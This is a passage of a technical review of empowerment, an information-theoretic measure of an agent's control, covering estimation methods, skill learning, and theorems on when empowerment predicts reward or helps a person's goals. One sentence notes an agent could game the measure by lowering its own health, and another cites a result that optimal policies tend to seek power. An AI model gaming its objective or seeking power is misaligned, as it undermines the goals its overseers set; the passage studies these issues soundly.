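In a continuous world, two action sequences rarely have exactly the same outcome distribution, so without noise, nearly every sequence is its own class. As Jung and colleagues point out, an agent with a finite list of sequences then has the same empowerment everywhere, the logarithm of the number of sequences. If the agent can also vary its actions continuously, its empowerment is infinite, because a noiseless continuous channel can carry unlimited information (Daubt and Redder, 2026, *C-STEP*).

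Jung and colleagues solve this by adding a little random noise to simulated worlds that have none. The noise represents the limited precision of real sensors or actuators and determines how finely the agent can tell outcomes apart. Suppose an agent can move a slider to any point on a one-metre track. Its empowerment is about 6.6 bits if its sensor reads the position to the nearest centimetre, and about 10 bits if it reads to the nearest millimetre. The absolute figure therefore depends as much on the sensor as on the track. Comparisons are more stable, because halving the length of the track lowers the figure by about 1 bit with either sensor.

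Daubt and Redder build on this stability. When the noise is small and the same everywhere, maximising capacity amounts to spreading the final states evenly over the region the agent can reach. They therefore define empowerment for noiseless continuous systems as the logarithm of that region's volume. A second control signal that leads to the same end point adds no volume, just as a second equivalent sequence adds no new reading. To estimate the volume, their program samples control signals, draws a boundary around the end points, and subtracts the regions in which the sampled paths ended in collisions. The score can be used to rank states, but it isn't a count of options, because it changes with the unit of length and is negative when the volume is less than one unit.

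### Directions of control

There is no general formula for the capacity of a continuous channel. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) names the linear Gaussian channel as one of the few special cases with a known solution, and several methods approximate the world by such a channel. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe four steps:

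1. Work out what the system would do if the agent did nothing, and how much a small change in each action would alter the final state.
2. Assume that the agent draws its actions from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the sensor.
4. Find the distribution of actions with the highest capacity, given a limit on their average total squared size, called the *power budget*.

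Without a power budget, the agent could overcome the noise by making its actions arbitrarily large. The approximate channel is

$$y = CFu + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ lists the actions, the matrix $F$ contains the sensitivities from the first step, and the matrix $C$ selects the parts of the state that the sensor registers.

In a small example, a puck starts at rest on a frictionless line, and the agent changes its velocity by $u_1$ at the start of the first step and by $u_2$ at the start of the second. Its final position is $2u_1 + u_2$ and its final velocity is $u_1 + u_2$.

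If the sensor registers only position, all sequences with the same value of $2u_1 + u_2$ are exactly equivalent. For example, pushing with strength 1 and then pulling back with strength 2 gives the same distribution over readings as doing nothing, although it leaves the puck moving. The merged sequences lie along lines, one for each average reading. As with the hidden floor switch, merging them is safe for the final reading but not for longer plans, because the difference in velocity would affect the reading after a third step.

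If the sensor registers velocity too, the puck has two independent directions of control. One is to push and then push again about 0.6 times as hard, which changes the readings by 2.62 units for each unit of effort. The other is to push and then pull back about 1.6 times as hard, which changes them by only 0.38 units. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds these directions and their strengths $\sigma_i$. With noise of variance 1 in each reading, the capacity is

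$$\max_{p_1 + p_2 + \dots = P}\; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma_i^2 p_i)$$

where $P$ is the power budget and $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of it.

The method for dividing the budget is called *water-filling*. It can be pictured as a tank whose floor has one section for each direction, at height $1/\sigma_i^2$, so stronger directions have lower sections. When $P$ units of water are poured in, each direction gets a share equal to the depth of water above its section. For the puck, the two heights are 0.15 and 6.85. One unit of water covers only the lower section, while ten units bring the surface to 8.5 and give the directions 8.35 and 1.65 units.

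| Sensor | Empowerment with power 1 | Empowerment with power 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 1.29 bits | 2.84 bits |
| Position and velocity | 1.49 bits | 3.09 bits |

A direction can therefore receive no power either because the sensor doesn't register it or because it is too weak to justify using any of the budget, like the second direction when the power is 1. Sequences that differ only in an unregistered direction are equivalent, but those that differ in a weak one are not, and discarding a weak direction could exclude useful actions. For example, to move the puck and leave it at rest, the agent has to push and then pull back equally hard, and this sequence lies almost entirely in the direction that water-filling leaves out.

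This approximation avoids listing action sequences. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences but only adds columns to the matrix. However, the approximation describes small actions in a smooth world. A robot a short distance from a wall has the same sensitivities as one in open space, so the calculation ignores the wall even if a larger action would hit it. The actions are also open-loop, meaning they are chosen in advance and don't respond to what happens along the way.

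Sensitivities normally come from a known model of the world. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, instead trained neural networks to turn camera images and action sequences into lists of numbers with a linear relation between them. The networks had to reconstruct the original images and actions from those numbers and predict later ones. In a test with a pendulum, the resulting map of empowerment looked similar to one calculated from the true dynamics. An agent rewarded only with this estimate learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it.

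### Codes that can be read from the outcome

Skill learning also avoids listing sequences or plans, and it lets the agent react. The agent receives a code $z$, which might be a number from 1 to 30 or a point on a sphere. The code stays fixed while a single policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ chooses actions based on the code and the current state, so each code selects one skill. Training rewards the agent when an observer could tell from the outcome which code it had received.

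The mathematics rests on a lower bound. Let $q(z|s)$ be a neural network's estimate of the probability of each code, given the outcome $s$. Then

$$I(Z;S) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(z|s)}{p(z)}\right]$$

with equality when the estimates are exactly right. The agent can estimate the right-hand side from its own experience, without a model of the world, and can use the quantity inside the brackets as a reward.

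Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende applied this bound to empowerment in 2015, but the input was still a fixed action sequence. According to *Scaling Empowered Agents*, their network is trained to reconstruct the whole sequence from the starting and final states. In 2016, Gregor and colleagues replaced the sequence with a code for a closed-loop policy.

One example from Gregor and colleagues closely resembles the 2005 remark about meta-actions. An agent has three options. The first always leads to one state, and the other two always lead to another. They say that the agent really has two *intrinsic* options. If the agent picks each of the three with probability 1/3, the outcome carries 0.92 bits of information about the choice. The first option earns a reward of 1.58 bits and the others earn 0.58 bits each, so an agent that can adjust its choices will pick the first more often. When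 it picks the first option with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4, all three earn 1 bit, as the optimality condition for capacity requires.

A learning agent can also try to make duplicate options differ by changing what they do, whereas merging only finds and ignores them. If a third state is within reach, the third option gets more reward by going there than by duplicating the second. The agent then has three distinct outcomes and 1.58 bits of empowerment.

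In their first experiment, the agent moved around a grid where random pushes followed 20% of its steps. It learned to go to a different small area for each of its 30 codes. However, the method was hard to train with neural networks and discouraged exploration. When the agent reached a new place, the classifier (the network that estimates the code) hadn't yet learned which code led there, so the reward was usually low.

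A second version drops the separate code and has the network infer each action from the final observation. In one test, the agent saw pairs of handwritten digits. Its actions could raise or lower either digit by one, and the program then displayed a random example of each digit from a large collection. The agent could see billions of different images but control only which of 100 pairs of digits they showed. After training with sequences of ten actions, the agent's effective number of options was 99.5.

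### What the agent could do and what its skills do

The distinction between potential and effective empowerment applies to skills too. Let $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, r)$ be the *effective empowerment* that the policy $\pi$ achieves from the starting state $r$. For skills, Ji and colleagues measure it as the mutual information between the code and the state at a random later time. *Potential empowerment* is then the best that any set of skills could do from the same start:

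$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{pot}}(r) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, r)$$

The codes are equally likely in these definitions. Ji and colleagues prove that this loses no generality, because the policy can assign more codes to a behaviour that the agent should use more often.

Potential empowerment is 0.56 bits when the agent has two steps and the button works half the time. An agent with two equally likely skills, "always wait" and "press until it lights", has an effective empowerment of 0.55 bits. If both skills are instead "press once, then wait", effective empowerment is zero, while potential empowerment is still 0.56 bits. Low effective empowerment can therefore mean that the place offers little control or that the agent's skills are poor.

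Skill-learning methods optimise effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting state. They make the agent better at using the options it has there, but they don't make it look for a better state. Gregor and colleagues argued that an agent looking for one should go where it expects to have the most control after learning, not where its current skills work best.

### *Scaling Empowered Agents*

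*Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026) combines the two kinds of empowerment by training two policies. The "potential" policy acts first, for 100 steps in the main experiments. The agent then receives a random code, and the "skill" policy takes over from the agent's current state. A classifier learns to identify the code from the state at the switch and a later state, and the skill policy receives the classifier's score as its reward. The potential policy's reward at each state is the average expected value of eight random skills starting there, so it learns to go where the current skills convey the most information.

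The largest test used Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The classifier's input was only the player's inventory. It excluded health, hunger and thirst because the agent could otherwise gain empowerment by learning to lower its health on purpose. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run without any reward from the game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method with the same amount of training. It also learned to avoid or kill monsters and to build shelters from plants and crafting tables.

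Two details make that comparison less clear-cut. The step total excludes the extra simulated steps used to train the classifier, about 0.9 for every counted step. Many of the achievements also consist of collecting or making things, so measuring empowerment over the inventory already directs the agent towards them.

The other tests used simulated robots, and what the robot did depended on what the classifier could see:

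| What the classifier sees | Where the potential policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|
| The full state of a four-legged robot and a ball | Middle of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
| Only the ball's position | The ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Only the positions of three blocks | The blocks | Knock them in different directions |

Two open-loop methods, Mohamed and Rezende's and LatentGCE, did much worse. LatentGCE is the learned linear Gaussian method from *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. Agents using either method didn't consistently approach the ball, and they barely moved in the first test. The experimenters wrote their own versions of both methods because complete public code wasn't available. Their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable, so its result may be weak evidence about open-loop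 empowerment in general.

The experiments also show that a high estimate of empowerment doesn't guarantee useful control. A more flexible classifier gave higher estimates in the first robot test, but the robot ended up farther from the middle and its skills covered less ground. In the ball test, skills trained with this classifier moved the ball into 280 cells of the arena, compared with 539 for the standard version. A flexible classifier can identify a code from tiny movements, so training doesn't reward larger ones. The standard method therefore adds noise to the robot states given to the classifier, which serves the same purpose as the sensor noise of Jung and colleagues.

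In Craftax-Classic, the version with the highest achievement count, more than 9, was trained without the correction that makes the score a lower bound on empowerment. The correction penalises exploration, so the training rule that produced the best player was different from the one that produced the best estimate of empowerment.

### Skills compared with meta-actions

The half-working button shows that a skill differs from a group of equivalent sequences because it can do something that none of them can do alone. Over five steps, the skill "press until it lights, then wait" carries out one of five action sequences, depending on when the lamp lights. As fixed sequences, all five belong to the same class, and each lights the lamp 50% of the time. The skill lights it 97% of the time because the agent chooses among the five based on what it sees.

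Skill learning also groups outcomes differently. An agent that knows the channel's table can read its exact meta-actions off the rows without further learning. In skill learning, the agent learns both a policy and a classifier, and the classifier in effect divides the outcomes into regions, one for each code. If there are fewer codes than reachable readings, some readings must share a code, much as different end states shared a group when Anthony and colleagues limited the number of sequences. With continuous codes, nearby codes usually produce similar behaviour, and the boundaries between skills are gradual.

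Keeping one sequence from each exact class is safe when the goal depends only on the final reading. Learned skills don't offer that guarantee because they may leave out some outcomes, and the missing ones can't be identified from a lower bound on empowerment.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* proves a weaker guarantee. If the classifier is exact and each update improves the policy for the current reward, the effective empowerment from a given starting state never falls between training rounds. But it may never reach the potential value. If every code produces the same behaviour, an exact classifier gives a score of zero to everything the agent has experienced, and an agent that continues this way forever still satisfies the theorem. The paper also notes that its assumptions don't hold for the neural networks used in practice.

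## Whether more distinguishable outcomes make better options

An agent's skills might reach the full potential empowerment of a state and still not be useful for anything. Capacity depends on which outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart, not on how valuable they are. For a freezing person, a switch that controls a heater and a switch that changes the colour of a clock's display each provide one bit of empowerment.

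### The hypothesis

Klyubin and colleagues summed up their advice in 2005 as keeping your options open, everything else being equal. Salge and colleagues later turned this into the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", which holds that seeking empowerment produces behaviour that is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They asked when seeking empowerment would prepare an agent for a task specified later. They also noted that it fails when the desired state has low empowerment, because an agent that maximises empowerment won't go there. For example, a robot that maximises empowerment would not fetch a parcel from a dead end.

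*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) applies the idea to training. It first trains an agent to seek empowerment and then fine-tunes it for particular tasks. This agent should start closer to the best policy for a new task than one with random initial settings, because it has already learned to reach states with useful options.

The hypothesis is easiest to justify in a deterministic world. Suppose the agent's task will be to stand in a particular cell after $n$ steps, and each of the $N$ cells is equally likely to be the target. The agent can reach $2^{\mathfrak{E}_n}$ cells, so its chance of success is $2^{\mathfrak{E}_n}/N$. In the 2005 maze, with ten steps, that chance is 85% from the best starting cell and about 22% from the worst. Empowerment also ranks the starting cells correctly if each cell's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution,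 because the expected best reward rises with the number of cells the agent can reach. This argument applies only when actions are deterministic and the task favors no cell in advance.

### Mazes and centrality

The early evidence comes from Klyubin and colleagues, who compared the ten-step empowerment of each cell in the maze with its average shortest distance to the other cells, a natural measure for an agent that may have to go anywhere. Empowerment tended to fall as average distance rose. They call the two "roughly anti-correlated" but give no coefficient.

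Some correlation is to be expected, because both measures summarise the same counts. Let $B_k$ be the number of cells within $k$ steps of the start, including the start itself. Then $n$-step empowerment is $\log_2 B_n$, and the average distance to the other cells is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \ge 0} (N - B_k)$$

because a cell $d$ steps away is missing from exactly the first $d$ counts. Empowerment uses the count at one horizon, while average distance uses the counts at all of them. The two measures rank cells similarly when cells with many others nearby also tend to have many at longer range. That needn't be so. A cell in a large hall at the end of a long corridor has plenty of neighbours but is far from everything else.

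Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, looked for the same relation in two much larger graphs. They used *closeness centrality*, which is high for a node whose average distance to the others is low. The first graph represented the world with the pushable box, with a node for each combined position of agent and box and a link for each action. They started with the agent in the same cell as the box and included every state the agent could reach in 30 steps, which gave 419,121 nodes. Their plots show a strong correlation between centrality and empowerment over three, five and seven steps, but only where the agent was close enough to reach the box. Farther away, centrality still varied but empowerment was flat.

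Cutting off an infinite world after 30 steps, though, puts states near the starting point in the middle of the resulting graph, so they would have high centrality even without the box. In the thesis that reprints the paper, Anthony repeated the comparison with graphs grown from two other starting points. The centrality values shifted but the pattern of correlation remained, which is some evidence that the cut-off didn't create the pattern.

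The second graph had 400,000 nodes and was *scale-free*, meaning that a few nodes had very many links and most had few, as on the web. Among the most central nodes, even two-step empowerment correlated strongly with centrality. With longer horizons, up to seven steps, the agent could reach almost the whole graph from those nodes, so their empowerment levelled off near its maximum and the correlation weakened.

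A horizon can therefore be too short or too long. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest horizon and lengthening it until some places score higher than others. They also concede that centrality calculated only from nearby nodes would probably have correlated with full centrality too. Five years later, Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet characterised, even partially, the worlds in which the relation holds. They suspected that such worlds have to be fairly uniform, since empowerment can't reflect anything beyond its horizon.

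None of these comparisons tested an agent on a task. A central starting point is useful when the goal could be anywhere and fewer steps are better. But as Klyubin and colleagues point out, a map of average distances would be little help in avoiding a predator.

### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues looked for theorems to replace these correlations. They work with potential empowerment, the best that any set of skills could do from a given state. Let $\mathcal{P}(r)$ be the set of all outcome distributions that the agent can produce from state $r$. They prove that

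$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{pot}}(r) = \min_q \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(r)} D(p\|q)$$

The capacity equals the radius of the set of reachable distributions. This radius is the largest divergence of any reachable distribution from a centre $q$, with $q$ chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible.

With the button that works half the time, the agent can set the probability of "lit" anywhere from 0 to 0.5 in one step. The best centre gives "lit" a probability of 0.2, which is its average probability when the agent chooses actions at the frequencies that achieve capacity. Any other centre would be farther from one end of the range.

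The theorem applies a known property of channels to the set of everything an agent can do. Its proof uses the same facts as the stopping rule for the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Every skill used at the optimum lies at a corner of the reachable set, at the full radius from the centre.

Ji and colleagues conclude that states with high empowerment are central. The centre in their theorem is a distribution over outcomes, and the connection with central places comes from their grid calculations. On an open 5 × 5 grid, the middle cell has the highest empowerment. When a key gives access to parts of the grid, the agent fetches the key and then goes to the middle. On 8 × 8 grids divided by a wall with a narrow opening, the opening has the highest empowerment if the agent looks far enough ahead.

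They also express empowerment in terms of waiting times. Suppose the agent keeps restarting from the same state until it gets a certain outcome. If it picks a skill at random each time, it needs two tries on average to light the working lamp, but if it always uses the right skill, it needs one. The logarithm of that ratio is 1 bit, and empowerment is the average of such logarithms. The calculation counts tries, not steps, so it doesn't prove that the maze correlation holds in general.

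### A guaranteed reward

Ji and colleagues then give the agent a task. Once it has its skills, each state gets a random reward from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, independently of the other states. The agent learns the rewards and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. An agent that picked without looking would earn zero on average. Let $J$ be the average for the agent that looks, and let $I$ be the mutual information between skill and outcome, measured in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Then

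$$J \ge \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

so each bit guarantees about 0.34 units of reward. In the simplest case, the variance of each state's reward equals the number of states. With this scaling, splitting every state into two equal halves doesn't change how much the skills' expected rewards vary.

The bound holds because outcomes can carry information about which skill the agent used only if the skills' outcome distributions differ from their average. Since every state has its own independent reward, skills with different outcome distributions usually have different expected rewards, and the agent gains by choosing the better one. To prove the bound, it is enough to consider a choice between one particular skill and a skill picked at random. Each earns zero on average, but the better of the two earns half the average gap between them.

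The actual reward can be much higher than the guarantee:

| What the agent controls | Bits | Guaranteed average reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working lamp | 1 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Faulty button | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 16 outcomes, each with certainty | 4 | 1.37 | 7.06 |

Ji and colleagues' calculations likewise show that the bound is most informative when an agent has firm control over a few outcomes. The table also shows that errors reduce capacity faster than reward. The faulty button has 53% of the working lamp's capacity but yields 80% of its average reward.

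### Two clear outcomes against three blurred ones

A lower bound doesn't show which of two states is better, and Ji and colleagues give an example in which capacity ranks the states in the wrong order. In the first state, the agent has two skills, and each always leads to its own final state. In the second, it has three skills, and each leads to its own final state 77% of the time and to each of the other two about 12% of the time.

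| | Two clear outcomes | Three blurred outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.95 |

This particular reversal depends on how the rewards are scaled. Their variance is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If the variance is 1 in both, the two clear outcomes give a slightly higher average reward, 0.564 compared with 0.550. But the reversal returns if the three skills are slightly more reliable. At 80% reliability, they have a capacity of 0.66 bits and an average reward of 0.592.

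The effect also appears without Gaussian rewards. Suppose someone picks one of three final states at random as the goal. An agent that can always reach two of these states but never the third will succeed 67% of the time, while the agent with the three blurred skills will succeed 77% of the time. An agent that seeks empowerment would leave the place with the 77% success rate for the one with the 67% rate.

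### Different outcomes with the same value

The bound assumes that each state's reward is independent of the others', so two neighboring states can differ in value as much as two distant ones. Many real rewards vary smoothly, and Ji and colleagues show that the guarantee then fails in continuous worlds.

In their construction, $K$ skills lead to $K$ different targets inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$. The agent has $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits of empowerment, where $\gamma$ is the probability that it has left its starting state when the outcome counts. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$. Adding targets increases empowerment without limit but doesn't raise this bound.

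The one-metre slider with a centimetre sensor has about 6.6 bits of empowerment, while a one-millimetre slider with a nanometre sensor has about 20. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, choosing the best position over the worst can gain up to one unit on the long slider but only up to a thousandth of a unit on the short one. Adding noise to the sensor would correct this only if the noise matched the scale on which differences matter, and choosing that scale takes some knowledge of the tasks.

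In finite worlds, the rewards may depend on things the agent controls poorly or not at all. Ji and colleagues consider reward distributions in which some patterns of reward across the states vary more than others. The guarantee is multiplied by the square root of the smallest variance of any pattern. If some pattern never varies, the guarantee is zero, and they prove that the agent's actual gain can be zero too, however many bits of empowerment it has. For example, an agent might be able to reach any of 16 final states that always share the same reward. It doesn't know the reward in advance, but its choice doesn't affect what it gets.

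*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent that edits its own internal model of the world. The agent can choose among $n$ versions of the model that are written differently but lead to identical behaviour. The channel from edits to versions has a capacity of $\log_2 n$ bits. The capacity is zero under the paper's alternative measure, which keeps only the consequences that matter for the agent's goals.

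Applied to action sequences, this approach would merge any two that have the same distribution over the consequences that matter. This would make the equivalence classes larger and remove worthless distinctions. But somebody would have to specify which consequences matter, so the measure would no longer be independent of the task.

### A person's goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine whether more distinguishable outcomes make better options for a person with an AI assistant. The person has one of $N$ equally likely goals, no two of which can be achieved together. An observer sees the resulting sequence of states but not the goal. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal and this sequence. They prove that goal revelation is at most the person's empowerment, measured over the whole sequence and with actions that can respond to what happens.

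They also prove a lower limit. In its simplest form, if the person achieves the goal with average probability $P$, and $P$ is at least $1/N$, goal revelation is at least

$$B = \log_2 N - h(1-P) - (1-P)\log_2(N-1)$$

If a person usually achieves their goals, an observer can usually infer the goal from the result, so the record must contain information about the goal. That information can get into the record only through the person's actions, so empowerment must be at least $B$ as well. For example, being able to achieve any of 16 goals 90% of the time requires at least 3.14 bits of empowerment.

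By the same formula, achieving one of three goals 77% of the time takes at least 0.57 bits, which is exactly what the three blurred skills provide. A 67% success rate could take as little as 0.33 bits, but the agent with the two clear outcomes uses a full bit and succeeds at most 67% of the time.

A person therefore needs capacity to achieve many different goals, but capacity isn't enough. In the main counterexample, an assistant chooses between two interfaces for a person with four goals and three steps. The first has seven working switches unrelated to the goals. The second lets the person enter any of four rooms, each of which fulfils one goal.

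| | Switches | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Possible records of states | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment over the whole record | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment over the final state only | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Chance of achieving the goal | 0% | 100% |

An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches under either definition. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that adding switches or steps can make the gap over the whole record arbitrarily large. Someone who pursues one of four goals can reveal at most 2 bits about which goal it is, so most of the 9 bits would be useless even if the switches could signal the goal.

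Different goals can also lead to the same behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues group such goals into classes, much as Klyubin and colleagues grouped action sequences with the same outcomes. If a hundred goals lead to only two ways of behaving, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal from a record of the behaviour.

Goal revelation isn't a reliable substitute for achievement either. Suppose an interface has two goals and delivers the intended one 90% of the time, with a recognisable failure otherwise. If rewiring makes each choice deliver the other goal, the user never succeeds, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. The rewiring doesn't change the capacity, because it only swaps rows of the table. A user who noticed the swap could compensate for it, but the result assumes that they keep choosing as before.

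To see how often the measures disagree without irrelevant outcomes or swapped goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of 50 states each. Every state had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits and the lower limit $B$ averaged 0.274. Since $B$ rises with the chance of achieving a goal, ranking states by $B$ ranks them by that chance. Capacity put two states in the same order as $B$ about 79% of the time (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.58), and the disagreement in the other cases comes from noise alone.

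### Where the results agree

The two sets of proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the outcomes are worth. Ji and colleagues guarantee some reward for every bit when each outcome has its own independent reward. Control over the switches would be valuable if each arrangement had such a reward, but the person in the counterexample has 9 bits and achieves nothing because only the rooms matter. Ji and colleagues also prove that the gain can be zero when rewards depend on something the agent doesn't control, as they do here.

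Both papers are consistent with the simplest result, that an agent with no capacity cannot influence its reward from the final outcome, because all its choices are equivalent.

Capacity and average reward also agree when, after relabelling the outcomes, the distributions reachable from one state include all those reachable from another. The first state then has at least as much capacity and, provided the rewards favour no outcome, at least as high an average reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves a related result about states with "more options" in this sense. For most ways of drawing the rewards, they have at least as much "POWER", the paper's measure of an agent's average ability to obtain reward.

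The two clear outcomes and the three blurred ones can't be compared in this way because neither set includes a copy of the other. The blurred set is larger but less reliable, and capacity gives more weight to reliability than average reward does. In a deterministic world, every outcome is equally reliable, so sets differ only in size and one state's set always includes a copy of the other's. This is why empowerment ranks the cells of the maze correctly when every cell is equally likely to be the goal.
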